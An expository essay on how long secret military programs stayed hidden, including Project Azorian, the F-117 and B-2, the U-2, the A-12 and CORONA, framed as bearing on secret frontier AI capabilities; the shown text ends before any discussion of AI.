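# How long secret weapons programs stayed hidden, and what that suggests for secret AI capabilities

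## What counts as keeping a weapons secret, and when does it end?

Governments develop some weapons and intelligence systems in secret so that rivals cannot copy them, build defenses against them or intervene to stop them. The United States has a formal classification system, under which officials restrict information according to the harm its release would do. Many secret programs of the last century have since become public through archives, court cases and memoirs, including the atomic bomb, spy planes, reconnaissance satellites, stealth aircraft, biological weapons and codebreaking. These cases give a rough record of how long large technical projects can stay hidden. The record is relevant to frontier AI (the most capable AI models of the day) because a company or government could also develop such a model and keep its capabilities secret.

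How long a program stayed secret depends on whom the secret was meant to exclude, what it covered, and which event counts as its end. In 1974 the CIA tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. The project stayed hidden for about five and a half years, counting to the first newspaper story, or more than forty, counting to the CIA's release of its own history.

### Classification, black projects and cover stories

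American officials mark sensitive information confidential, secret or top secret if they would expect its unauthorized disclosure to cause, respectively, damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy*, an article on the defense news site The War Zone, traces the system to an order that President Franklin D. Roosevelt signed in March 1940. Someone with a clearance at one of these levels can see a file at that level only if they also have a "need to know", meaning a job-related reason to see it.

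A special access program is a set of security rules that tightens that second condition by limiting a body of information to a named list of people. Someone already on the list nominates each newcomer, who signs a secrecy agreement and accepts random polygraph tests. A single program can hold material at several classification levels, so special access is not a level above top secret, as outsiders often assume.

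The Pentagon acknowledges some of these programs. For the B-21 bomber, it publishes most of the funding but keeps the technology secret. In an unacknowledged special access program, informally called a "black project", even the existence of the work is classified, and the funding is in classified or disguised parts of the budget. The RQ-170 stealth drone had this status until the Air Force acknowledged it. The Secretary of Defense can also "waive" an unacknowledged program, which exempts it from the normal rules on reporting to Congress.

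Hiding a secret program's budget does little good when outsiders are bound to notice its activity. The agency then uses a cover story, a false but believable public explanation for what people see. The CIA used an elaborate one for Project Azorian, its project to salvage a Soviet submarine. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the Soviet navy lost the submarine, which carried three nuclear missiles, in the Pacific in 1968, searched for it and gave up. American intelligence found the wreck more than three miles down. The CIA then had a 36,000-ton ship built, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, that could lower a giant claw to the seabed. The billionaire Howard Hughes posed as its owner and announced that it would mine manganese nodules, lumps of ore that lie on the ocean floor.

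The reasons for the cover came out in later litigation. *Military Audit Project v. Casey* (1981), a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., quotes at length an affidavit by Brent Scowcroft, President Gerald Ford's national security adviser. Scowcroft wrote that a foreign power that learned of American sponsorship could take countermeasures that would make the mission impossible. The CIA's finance director, Thomas Yale, explained that the payments needed as much disguise as the ship. News that the government was buying large amounts of "drill string", the pipe that reaches down to the seabed, would have been enough to expose the project. The agency also couldn't use its normal procedures for classified payments, because those would have identified the buyer as the government. It paid through intermediaries so that the money would blend in with ordinary commercial transactions.

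### Secret from whom, and secret in what respect?

Rival governments, the public, the legislature and most of a government's own officials are separate audiences, and a program can be secret from one while another knows about it. In the early 1980s, an Army operation code-named Yellow Fruit ran an unacknowledged program out of commercial offices fifteen minutes' drive from the Pentagon. According to a 1989 Army War College publication cited by The War Zone, the Pentagon's senior leaders didn't learn of it until after a 1983 audit found discrepancies in its accounts. For a few weeks in early 1975, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the three main television networks and several other outlets knew about Azorian's submarine but kept it from the public, having agreed to hold the story in return for CIA briefings.

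The second question is what the government hides. Existence secrecy conceals that a program exists, capability secrecy conceals what its product can do, and design secrecy conceals how the product works. These can end at very different times. The Air Force flew the F-117 stealth attack aircraft for years before admitting that it existed. The government has already announced the B-21 bomber, so only its capability and design are left to protect.

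Azorian fits this scheme a little awkwardly. The *Glomar Explorer* was in port at Long Beach, California, for months, and its supposed owner advertised it. In 1976 the government printed a brochure that listed the ship's lifting capacity as up to 8.5 million pounds from a depth of 17,000 feet. The CIA concealed the fact that a government program was behind the ship, and what that program was for. This is best treated as existence secrecy, and it shows that a program can stay hidden while its hardware is in plain view.

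### One start date and three possible ends

A concealment duration is the time from a program's start to one of three end dates: when an adversary learns of it, when someone reports it publicly, or when the government officially acknowledges it. A duration is close to meaningless unless the reader knows which end date it uses.

Even a program's start can be hard to date, because programs grow out of studies and proposals. Researchers usually look for a signed approval or the founding of a dedicated office, and Azorian has several possible dates. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) presents the CIA's internal history of the operation, published through the National Security Archive, a private research group that sues and petitions for government records. That history dates the CIA's project staff to 1 July 1969 and President Richard Nixon's approval to August. Scowcroft's affidavit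 cites a top-secret approval of 20 October 1969. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release*, by the historian M. Todd Bennett (2024), picks August 1970, when the board that set American intelligence priorities gave the salvage its highest ranking and so moved it from design into production. The choice changes the measured duration by up to thirteen months, which matters much more for a five-year secret than for a forty-year one. July 1969 is the most natural start, because from then on the CIA had a dedicated staff whose work it had to keep secret.

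The adversary knowledge date is the earliest date for which there is evidence that a rival government knew of the program. The evidence may come from the rival's archives, defectors, diplomatic papers, or a visible reaction. It tends to surface late, and new documents nearly always move the date earlier, so a secrecy period measured to this date is best read as a maximum.

It is unclear when the Soviets learned of Azorian. Two Soviet naval vessels watched the *Glomar Explorer* for almost fourteen days during the salvage in the summer of 1974, then left without interfering. William Colby, then the CIA director, later wrote that the Soviet crew had noticed nothing suspicious. Yet *Top Secret*, in Invention & Technology, reports that an anonymous source told the Soviet Embassy in Washington before the salvage that the United States planned to raise a submarine. If that is correct, Moscow had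 the essential fact in advance but does not seem to have acted on it. The formal complaint that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered on 29 March 1975 referred only to press reports, according to *Soviet Query on Submarine Salvage*, a memorandum from Secretary of State Henry Kissinger to Ford (Kissinger, 1975). A government might cite newspapers to protect a better source, but it is more likely that someone in the embassy received the tip and nobody connected it to a mining ship. Archives often record that a government received information without recording whether it believed it.

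The complaint is the earliest firm evidence of Soviet knowledge. The CIA's public account says that the Soviets were aware by late June 1975, when they had a ship guarding the site, but the diplomatic record shows that they knew three months earlier. More such papers may emerge, since Dobrynin's top-secret account of his next meeting with Kissinger, *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1975), went online in English translation only in January 2025. In it, Kissinger assures him that the United States will conduct no operations involving Soviet submarines, "now or in the future". Ford had already approved a second attempt on the wreck, and he did not cancel it until June.

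The public report date is the date of the first credible press or open-source account. It is the easiest of the three dates to establish because anyone can check it in a newspaper archive, but it can be hard to decide which account was the first credible one. For example, in June 1974, before the *Glomar Explorer* sailed, burglars broke into a Hughes office, and a document describing the mission went missing. The police search set off rumors, and on 7 or 8 February 1975 (accounts differ) the *Los Angeles Times* printed an incomplete and partly garbled story. The columnist Jack Anderson gave the full version on national radio on 18 March, and Seymour Hersh followed in the *New York Times* the next day. The two possible dates are about six weeks apart, but in other cases a vague early story can precede a solid one by years.

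The official acknowledgement date is the date the government that ran the program admitted it. Press releases, declassification orders and court filings usually give an exact day, but governments admit things in pieces. In August 1975 a committee of the National Security Council decided to admit that the United States owned the Glomar Explorer, and ordered that "no further facts" come out. The government disclosed its ownership in a lawsuit over Los Angeles's attempt to tax the ship. It admitted the CIA's involvement in June 1977, but in 1981 it still refused to confirm that the purpose had been to raise a submarine. According to Bennett, a CIA press release of November 1992 acknowledged that the agency had found human remains aboard the wreck, which reveals the purpose. The CIA released a heavily redacted internal history on 12 February 2010, and many accounts treat that release as its admission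 of the program.

| Where the clock stops | Date | Years since 1 July 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported anonymous tip to the Soviet Embassy | Before the salvage of July–August 1974 | About 5 at most |
| First newspaper story | 7 or 8 February 1975 | 5.6 |
| Full account on radio | 18 March 1975 | 5.7 |
| Soviet diplomatic complaint | 29 March 1975 | 5.7 |
| Decision to admit US ownership of the ship | 8 August 1975 | 6.1 |
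| Government admits the CIA's involvement | 8 June 1977 | 7.9 |
| CIA admits finding human remains | November 1992 | 23.4 |
| CIA releases its internal history | 12 February 2010 | 40.6 |
| Most of the 128,000 program files | Still closed in 2024 | At least 55 |

Statisticians would call the last row a censored case, because the secrecy has not ended and only its minimum duration is known. Historians still cannot say exactly what the claw brought up.

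The forty-year figure makes secrecy look more effective than it was, because it mostly measures how long an agency can decline to discuss something. The Soviet government and readers of the *New York Times* knew the outline from the spring of 1975, so the relevant figure for strategic surprise is five or six years.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

That long refusal began as a diplomatic choice. When Ford met his advisers on the day of Hersh's story, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to confirm the operation as a major American achievement. Colby objected. According to a record of the meeting described by Unredacted (2012), the National Security Archive's blog, he recalled the U-2 affair of May 1960, when President Dwight Eisenhower took responsibility for a spy plane lost over the Soviet Union and a summit in Paris collapsed. Colby did not want to put Moscow under pressure to respond,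 and Ford sided with him. Scowcroft later told the court that states know they spy on one another and tolerate it, but a state that receives an official admission has to retaliate in some way.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, made it harder for agencies to stay silent. An agency could normally release the records, say that it had none, or say that it had some but the law exempted them. The last answer confirms that the records exist. In March 1975 the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked for the CIA's records of its attempts to persuade the press not to report on Azorian, and admitting that it had any would have revealed the operation. According to Bennett, Walter Lloyd, who had run Azorian's cover, came up with a fourth answer. In its letter of 21 May 1975, the CIA stated that government involvement "can neither be confirmed nor denied" and that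 whether the records existed was itself classified. Lawyers now call this a Glomar response.

The practice of refusing to confirm or deny information is older than the Glomar Explorer. In 1878 the Secretary of State, William Evarts, ordered his staff to answer neither yes nor no to outside questions about the department's business, as the archivist David Langbart (2024) found in *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer*. From 1975, such a reply also had to survive a lawsuit.

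In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit reversed a ruling in the CIA's favor and required the agency to explain its refusal publicly, in as much detail as it could, before a court looked at secret evidence. Aid and colleagues, among others, incorrectly write that the court upheld the CIA. After that ruling, the government conceded the CIA's role and released part of the files, and in 1981 the same court let it withhold the rest. The judges reasoned that a ship that could plausibly mine the seabed and plausibly raise a submarine might have had a third purpose, such as tapping undersea cables, and that the submarine story might itself be a fallback cover. The Justice Department's *FOIA Update* (1981) quotes their view that the CIA needed to be able "to engineer controlled leaks of disinformation". The submarine story turned out to be true, but public report dates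 have a general weakness, because the first credible story about a program may be one that its owners planted.

In 1982, President Ronald Reagan ordered that agencies "shall refuse" to confirm or deny that records exist when their existence is classifiable. Under the current order, from 2009, agencies "may" refuse. Leaks do not override such a refusal. The Office of Government Information Services' *NCND/Glomar* (2024) explains that a requester must point to a documented official disclosure of virtually the same information, and that one agency's admission generally does not count against another. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because the agency had itself acknowledged having them. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) contrasts this with the privacy group's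 own suit against the National Security Agency over a reported partnership with Google, in which the agency's refusal stood despite widespread news coverage.

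## How long did stealth aircraft stay hidden?

The CIA needed a cover story for Azorian because anyone in Long Beach could see the ship. The US Air Force hid its stealth aircraft mainly by keeping outsiders away from them. It tested them at Area 51, a closed base in the Nevada desert, and for years it flew the first operational model only at night. A stealth aircraft reflects so little energy back to enemy radar that it is detected late or not at all. American engineers developed the first ones in the 1970s, after Soviet-made air defenses destroyed many American-made aircraft in Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

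According to *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021), the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, started the stealth program in 1974. They wanted to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten. Detection range grows only with the fourth root of an aircraft's radar cross-section, the size it appears to have on radar, so a tenfold cut in range requires a 10,000-fold cut in cross-section. An ordinary plane shrunk that much would be the size of a gnat. The engineers kept the plane at roughly normal size, shaped its surfaces to scatter radar waves away from the receiver, and added materials that absorb some of the energy.

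### The F-117

In early 1977 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, put every stealth program under special access controls as soon as he learned of them, according to Young's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2022), a dissertation on American bomber programs. The controls kept the technology from the Soviet Union. They also freed the programs from "cumbersome" acquisition rules and from most oversight, since only a handful of members of Congress knew about them at first. According to Lockheed Martin's *What is Operation Nighthawk Landing?*, the company's small stealth prototype, Have Blue, first flew later that year.

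*The Black Jet* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1990) dates the Air Force's decision to develop a full-size attack aircraft, the F-117, to December 1978, the aircraft's first flight to 18 June 1981 and its entry into service to 26 October 1983. December 1978 is the best start date for the F-117 because the earlier Have Blue program had only tested the idea.

The existence of stealth technology stopped being secret less than two years later. On 22 August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said at a press conference with Perry and an Air Force general, Kelly Burke, that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defenses could not successfully intercept. Young gives several reasons for the decision. Leaks were multiplying as the programs grew, and Congress was about to require a status report on a new bomber. Brown also wanted the planned stealth bomber to get a fair hearing against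 the B-1, a conventional bomber that President Jimmy Carter had cancelled in 1977 and that many in the Air Force wanted back.

Secrecy had been hurting the stealth bomber's chances. In July 1980 an Air Force advisory board recommended putting a modified B-1 into production, and most of the members assigned to the study did not know the stealth programs existed. Brown said years later that without the announcement, the B-1's supporters "might have been able to kill the B-2". Critics accused Carter of giving away a military secret in an election year, and a House subcommittee held hearings on the leaks.

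The F-117 itself remained unacknowledged for another eight years, though the press wrote about a rumored "stealth fighter" for much of that time. This speculation had started by August 1985, when a secret American intelligence estimate of likely Soviet reactions to stealth borrowed from it. Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of declassified documents on Area 51, found that a page of the estimate marked Top Secret contained a figure of design considerations for stealth aircraft. The figure was credited to the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, and the shape it showed was very different from the F-117's. Richelson reads this as a sign that the Air Force may have limited what even intelligence analysts could learn about American stealth work.

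To keep the aircraft secret, the Air Force based them at Tonopah, a remote airfield 160 miles north of Las Vegas, and delivered each one at night in the hold of a cargo plane. Once a week, pilots and mechanics left the Las Vegas area on a chartered airliner and came back four days later, unable to tell their families where they had been. Work often began an hour after sunset. By 1990 the wing had 2,500 military personnel and 1,000 civilians.

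The secrecy also limited how the Air Force could use the aircraft. It nearly used the F-117 in the 1986 strikes on Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that the plane existed, according to Richelson. The F-117 first saw combat three years later, in Panama.

On 11 July 1986 an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California, far outside the Nevada ranges, killing its pilot. A second fatal crash followed in Nevada in October 1987. The Air Force restricted both accident reports to people with special access, and the Pentagon confirmed the Bakersfield crash only 28 months later, when it acknowledged the aircraft. The crash may well have added to the rumors, but it did not force an official admission.

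Flying only in the dark probably made accidents like the two crashes more likely, although *The Black Jet* does not say so. It gives spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of which way is up, as the main cause of both crashes, and the cockpit panel layout as a contributor. The wing's commander remarked that a first flight in a single-seat aircraft is much easier when the pilot can see outside.

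The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 on 10 November 1988. Its spokesman, Dan Howard, said the aircraft had to start flying in daylight if its squadrons were to work with other units, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years* (1988). The Air Force's news release, reprinted on the aviation blog Luftfahrt-History, likewise said the aircraft could now be "fully integrated into operational plans". Unnamed officials added that the Air Force was about to show its new stealth bomber, on 22 November. The newspaper called the F-117 "a poorly kept secret", and workers at Lockheed's plant in Burbank had already gone to court claiming that chemicals there were making them ill. Keeping the F-117's existence secret by then protected little, and it kept 52 finished aircraft out of ordinary war planning.

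Even then, officials refused to discuss the F-117's cost, dimensions, speed, materials or combat role. The one photograph they released was taken from an angle that showed the flat panels but hid the outline. *Aviation Week* published a telephoto photo of the full silhouette on 1 May 1989, though some of its editors thought the picture too grainy to use, according to the magazine's *From The Archives*. The public first saw the aircraft up close on 21 April 1990, when two landed at Nellis Air Force Base outside Las Vegas. *The Black Jet* says the Air Force kept the aircraft secret for eleven years, counting up to that date.

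The F-117 was still hard to detect after its existence became public, and its military value depended on that. On 17 January 1991, more than two years after the acknowledgement, F-117s attacked Baghdad, and Iraq's radar defenses could not detect them.

### The B-2

The stealth bomber program's existence, by contrast, was secret for about three years at most, and for most of that time the bomber was only a set of design studies. The Pentagon started work on it in the autumn of 1978, after Brown had won Carter's approval. In October 1981, a month before Northrop won the contract, President Ronald Reagan announced that the country would buy 132 of the bombers.

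The B-2 bomber's cost stayed secret longer than its existence. In June 1986, after months of pressure from John Dingell, who chaired the House energy and commerce committee, and other members of Congress, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put the cost of development and 132 aircraft at $36.6 billion in 1981 dollars. By late 1988 the estimate had risen to $42.5 billion in the same dollars. A program that large was hard to hide from Congress, which had to fund it each year and later wrote new reporting rules for secret programs.

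The Air Force hid the B-2's shape until 22 November 1988, about ten years after the program started. It displayed the bomber on the ground before its first flight in 1989, whereas the F-117 had flown for more than seven years before the government acknowledged it. Secrecy had let the B-2's managers make expensive decisions with little outside review, such as starting to build aircraft before the design and testing were finished, knowing that they would have to redo some of the work. Young notes that when the bomber became public, the shortfalls in the early aircraft gave critics an argument for buying fewer.

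### Aircraft that never entered service

DARPA and the Air Force also paid for demonstrators, aircraft built to prove a technique and then retired. Northrop's Tacit Blue tested whether a plane with curved surfaces could watch a battlefield from close by without enemy radar finding it. According to Richelson, work began in 1978, the single aircraft made the first of its 135 flights in February 1982, and the program ended in 1985. Most accounts say the Air Force unveiled it in 1996, eighteen years after work began and eleven after the last flights.

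McDonnell Douglas's Bird of Prey program ran from 1992 to 1999 and made 38 flights, starting in 1996. The Air Force declassified its existence in 2002, ten years after the program began and three years after it ended. By most accounts, Sea Shadow, an experimental ship that Lockheed built for DARPA and the Navy, was tested in secret in the mid-1980s and first shown publicly in 1993. It is less clear when Have Blue became public. *The Black Jet* described it by name in July 1990, at most sixteen years after the stealth program began, but an official may have mentioned it earlier.

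The Air Force acknowledged the F-117 and showed the B-2 while both had most of their careers ahead of them. It kept Tacit Blue and Bird of Prey secret for years after they had stopped flying, probably because there is almost no pressure to disclose a retired demonstrator. It has no squadron that needs to train with others by day and no production budget to defend in Congress, and it can no longer crash on public land. Very few people ever worked on it. The Air Force also gains little from disclosure while newer aircraft still use the same methods. Northrop relied heavily on Tacit Blue when it designed the B-2, so disclosing Tacit Blue in the 1980s would have revealed something about the B-2. The Air Force's fact sheet on Bird of Prey says that it declassified the aircraft because "its design techniques had become standard practice".

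This explanation is partly guesswork, since the Air Force gave a reason only for Bird of Prey. The pattern is also weaker than it looks. Measured from the start of the program, Bird of Prey was secret for about as long as the F-117, and only Tacit Blue stayed secret much longer. However, any demonstrators that are still secret are missing from the record, so the known ones probably understate how long a retired demonstrator can stay secret.

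### The RQ-170 and RQ-180 drones

Stealth shaping helps hide an aircraft from radar, but not from people with cameras. Observers spotted the RQ-170, a Lockheed reconnaissance drone, in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and nicknamed it the "Beast of Kandahar". In 2009, Washington admitted that the drone existed, according to Il Giornale's *Cosa sappiamo del misterioso drone stealth Usa RQ-170 Sentinel*. The program's start date is not public, so its total time in hiding is unknown, but the admission came at most a few years after the first sightings. One of the drones came down in Iran in December 2011 and the Iranians recovered it, which gave a rival government access to the hardware two years after the admission.

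The Air Force still hides most of what the RQ-170 can do. The number of aircraft, their sensors and their operating altitude remain classified. In January 2026 an aviation enthusiast in Puerto Rico recorded one near the end of the American operation against Venezuela, and officials did not confirm its involvement. In September 2026 the 30th Reconnaissance Squadron won an award for its work in 2025, which included 87 missions in three regions. The published account of the award mentioned low-observable drones but did not name the RQ-170. *New Details About Secretive RQ-170 Sentinel Drone Squadron Shared With New Award* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the squadron as one of two known to fly the aircraft and says details of its activities very rarely come out.

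The government has never acknowledged the RQ-180, a larger reconnaissance drone. Bill Sweetman reported its existence for *Aviation Week* more than a decade ago, and the press made up its name, modeling it on the RQ-170. Starting on 18 March 2026, people near Larissa Air Base in Greece saw a large black flying wing in daylight. A local news site identified it as a B-2. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mysterious Drone Sighting in Greece Leads to RQ-180 Speculation* reports that Sweetman pointed out differences from a B-2 in the tail and wingtips and judged it "more than likely" an RQ-180.

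More videos followed in April, which The Aviationist's *Lady of Larissa Flies Again* (2026) called the clearest view yet. In *New Views Of Massive RQ-180 Stealth Drone Flying Over Greece*, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) used them to identify two angled camera windows and a bulge that probably houses a radar, and guessed that the drone's wingspan was around 130 feet. They suggested that it may no longer be possible to keep the drone hidden and that the Pentagon might soon acknowledge it, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have done so by October.

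Officials admitted the F-117 existed half a year before the public got a clear picture of it. They have not admitted that the RQ-180 exists, even though the public has detailed video of it.

| Program and start | What became public | Date | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have Blue (stealth program, 1974) | Name and purpose, in a magazine | By July 1990 | 16 at most |
| F-117 (December 1978) | Stealth technology, by announcement | 22 August 1980 | 1.7 |
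| F-117 | Press speculation about a stealth fighter | By August 1985 | 6.7 at most |
| F-117 | Official acknowledgement | 10 November 1988 | 9.9 |
| F-117 | Full outline, in a press photograph | 1 May 1989 | 10.4 |
| F-117 | First public display | 21 April 1990 | 11.3 |
| B-2 (autumn 1978) | Official announcement of the purchase | October 1981 | About 3 |
| B-2 | Official cost | June 1986 | About 8 |
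| B-2 | Shape, at a public display | 22 November 1988 | About 10 |
| Tacit Blue (1978) | Official acknowledgement | 1996, the usual date | About 18 |
| Sea Shadow (start uncertain) | First public showing | 1993, by most accounts | Unknown |
| Bird of Prey (1992) | Official acknowledgement | 2002 | About 10 |
| RQ-170 (start not public) | Official acknowledgement | 2009 | Unknown |
| RQ-180 (start not public) | Press reports only | Still unacknowledged in 2026 | More than 10 |

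### What did the Soviet Union know?

The table doesn't give dates for when adversaries found out because the evidence is thin. The Soviets knew that stealth worked by the August 1980 press conference at the latest, and knew of the F-117 by the November 1988 announcement at the latest, but they may have learned of either earlier. CIA officials had worried since the early 1960s about what Soviet satellites could see at Area 51, but that shows only that the Soviets had a way to find out.

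Part of the science behind stealth aircraft came from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who in 1962 published a method for calculating how radar waves scatter from objects with sharp edges. Ordinary optics predicts the reflection from a smooth surface but leaves out the extra electric currents that a radar wave creates near an edge. Ufimtsev calculated the scattering from those currents, so engineers could work out the surface and edge effects separately and add them together. The US Air Force translated the work in 1971. Denys Overholser, a mathematician at Lockheed, found it and saw that it could be used to calculate the radar cross-section of a whole aircraft. His boss, Ben Rich, later called it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology".

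According to Richelson, the Soviet air force had neither classified nor used Ufimtsev's paper. Any foreign laboratory could have read the theory. The American secret was that Lockheed had used the theory to build a working aircraft, using computers to do the very long calculations.

In February 1984, CIA analysts felt certain that the Soviets had had no stealth program in the 1970s. They thought an intensified Soviet research effort had probably begun in the early 1980s because of the high American interest in stealth. That timing fits the 1980 announcement, and Soviet planners plausibly learned from the publicity where to look. But these are American estimates of Soviet research, so they cannot show when Moscow learned of any particular aircraft. The CIA was also still seeking clearances for some of its own analysts to study American stealth work at the time.

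Soviet military theorists saw early how important stealth could be. Westwick writes that they combined it with precision-guided weapons in what they called the "reconnaissance-strike complex", and that American planners recognized the implications more fully after studying the Soviet response. He dates the Soviet thinking about this wider revolution in warfare to the 1970s. That early date is weak evidence that Moscow knew of Have Blue, because strategists could have developed the general idea first and added stealth after Brown announced it.

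Knowing about stealth was also not enough to copy it. Lockheed and Northrop had to shape panels to unprecedented tolerances and handle radar-absorbing coatings whose properties changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. They kept designers and machinists in the same building so that the machinists could tell the designers which parts were impossible to build. According to Westwick, other countries have struggled to match that manufacturing skill.

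## How long did spy planes and reconnaissance satellites stay hidden?

Historians can only guess when the Soviet government learned of the first stealth aircraft. They know much more about when it discovered American spy planes and satellites, because Soviet officials protested some of the flights and some secret Soviet papers about the satellites are now public. The Soviet government often knew of an American system years before the American public did, and decades before the US government acknowledged it.

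### The U-2

The U-2 was a single-engine jet that the CIA flew at around 70,000 feet, out of reach of the Soviet fighters and missiles of the time. Eisenhower approved the project in November 1954. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*, its pilots were officially Lockheed test pilots. The first U-2 to fly over the Soviet Union, on 4 July 1956, brought back photographs of Leningrad's shipyards.

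Eisenhower worried mainly about detection. According to a CIA account reprinted in the C&E Museum's *Metz, France*, he told his aide, Colonel Andrew Goodpaster, to have the operation suspended at any sign that the Soviets had discovered or tracked a flight. The CIA's managers replied that reports on tracking would take another 36 hours and asked whether they could keep flying in the meantime.

On 10 July the Soviet government handed the US Embassy in Moscow a protest note. The Soviets misidentified the plane as a "twin-engine medium bomber" of the US Air Force, but they gave details of the routes of the first two flights. They left out Moscow and Leningrad because their radar operators had lost the plane there.

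Soviet radar operators improved within days. The CIA intercepted some of their radar signals and summarized what it learned in a March 1958 report, posted by The Black Vault, a website that collects released government records. According to the report, the Soviets followed a U-2 for about 3,000 miles on 10 July 1956 with only two short gaps, and one of their altitude readings, 68,800 feet, was off by 100 feet. The adversary knowledge date is therefore 10 July 1956 at the latest, six days after the first flight over Soviet territory and about twenty months after Eisenhower approved the program.

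The CIA paused the flights and then resumed them, making 24 over the Soviet Union in all. Soviet diplomats complained only in private, probably because a public complaint would have meant admitting that their air defenses couldn't reach the plane. Washington also had reason to keep quiet, because the flights violated Soviet airspace. Both governments kept the flights secret from their citizens for almost four years. The CIA briefed only selected members of Congress, according to the table of contents of its official history (CIA, 1992).

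The arrangement ended once the Soviets could shoot down a U-2. On 1 May 1960 they downed one flown by Francis Gary Powers. The US government claimed that a weather research plane had strayed off course, and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that he had the pilot alive. Eisenhower admitted to the spying within days, so the program was publicly reported and officially acknowledged in the same month, five and a half years after it began.

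Outside historians had to wait much longer for the details. CIA historians finished a classified account in 1992, and the agency published a heavily redacted version of the U-2 part in 1998, according to the National Security Archive. The archive requested a fuller release in 2005, and the CIA completed its review in June 2013, according to a commentary on the text by the aviation writer Chris Pocock.

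### The A-12 and the SR-71

After the Soviets tracked the U-2 easily, the CIA wanted a successor that could outrun missiles as well as fly above them. Lockheed designed the A-12, a single-seat reconnaissance plane that flew at about three times the speed of sound. It led to two closely related Air Force aircraft. The YF-12A was a fighter meant to intercept Soviet bombers, and the SR-71 was a two-seat reconnaissance plane.

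Lockheed won the A-12 contract in 1959. According to a 1964 press article in the CIA's files, dummy companies handled the subcontracting, and aviation journalists who found out about the aircraft agreed to keep quiet. By then Lockheed had reportedly built at least eleven.

The Black Vault's *Project Oxcart*, which reproduces a CIA text, describes a debate among officials in 1962 and 1963 over whether to reveal the YF-12A on purpose. Supporters thought the interceptor would be a good cover because a purely tactical aircraft would reveal nothing about spying. CIA officials and two presidential advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, objected that showing any version would expose the design and help the Soviets develop countermeasures. The objectors won at first, but the Air Force wanted to use the technology in its B-70 bomber, and Congress was considering a subsidy for a supersonic airliner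 that could also use it.

President Lyndon Johnson announced an aircraft he called the "A-11" on 29 February 1964. *Aviation Week* later explained that the name was deliberately false and that the photographs the Air Force released showed the YF-12A. Seven months after the announcement, the Air Force invited reporters to watch one fly at Edwards Air Force Base in California. *Aviation Week* sent an engineer, who tried to estimate the plane's performance from what he saw. Johnson also made the SR-71 public in 1964, as *The First Public Acknowledgment Of The Existence Of The SR71 Blackbird* (2013) recounts.

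Johnson had revealed that the United States had an aircraft that flew at 2,000 miles an hour above 70,000 feet, which gave away part of the capability secret. He kept the existence of the CIA's plane, the A-12, secret. The two aircraft looked so alike that anyone who glimpsed an A-12 would most likely have taken it for the one in the newspapers.

The CIA stopped flying the A-12 in 1968, but it's unclear when the government first acknowledged the plane. The CIA had certainly done so by September 2007, when it borrowed one from the Air Force to display at its headquarters. That loan prompted the agency's own account of the aircraft, Robarge's *Archangel*. The acknowledgement probably came years earlier, so 48 years is an upper limit on how long the plane stayed secret.

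### CORONA and the Discoverer cover story

In the late 1950s the United States had two programs to photograph the Soviet Union from space. The public one was an Air Force satellite, later named SAMOS, that would develop its film in orbit and transmit the pictures by radio. Eisenhower had ordered that the program's existence remain unclassified, although its operations and pictures would be secret. The Pentagon's telephone directory for April 1961 listed the director of the SAMOS project (Richelson 2008, *Out of the Black*).

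SAMOS was running late, and on 7 February 1958 Eisenhower approved a secret alternative. Richelson's *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (2007) describes this CIA-led program, named CORONA. Its satellites took pictures on film and dropped the film back to Earth in a capsule. People nearby would notice the rocket launches, so the government announced a scientific satellite program called "Discoverer" to explain them. The first successful mission, in August 1960, lasted one day and covered more Soviet territory than four years of U-2 flights.

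The cover story seemed at risk as early as June 1958, when *Aviation Week* published an article on the Air Force's satellite work that alarmed Richard Bissell, who ran both CORONA and the U-2 for the CIA. A colleague checked the article and reassured him that it held "a few primary facts intermingled with a considerable amount of editorial speculation". Because the Air Force program was public, a reporter could write about spy satellites without learning that a second program existed.

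Soviet officials suspected Discoverer before it had returned any pictures. On 6 October 1959 Ivan Serbin, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, wrote to the party leadership about the satellites (available in English as the Wilson Center's *Report by the Director of CC CPSU Department of Military Industry*, 1959). Serbin had noticed that the American press reported the launches without giving radio frequencies or orbits. He thought the satellites might carry television cameras for surveillance or help the Americans aim ballistic missiles. He admitted that nobody in the Soviet Union was tracking them and recommended using agents to find out the frequencies.

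By the end of 1961, Soviet suspicion about the Discoverer satellites had become knowledge. Vysotskiy (1962), a Soviet major general, wrote in *American Military Technical Means of Combat in Space*, an article in a top-secret military journal, that the Discoverers were reconnaissance satellites and that 11 of the 25 put in orbit so far had returned capsules of film. He estimated that cameras then in development would show objects between 0.7 and 18 meters across. He called Discoverer experimental and treated it as a step toward SAMOS, so he seems to have missed that the CIA was already running a working spy satellite. But he knew that it took pictures from orbit and sent the film home, which the cover story was meant to hide. The issue went to press on 29 December 1961, less than four years after Eisenhower approved CORONA.

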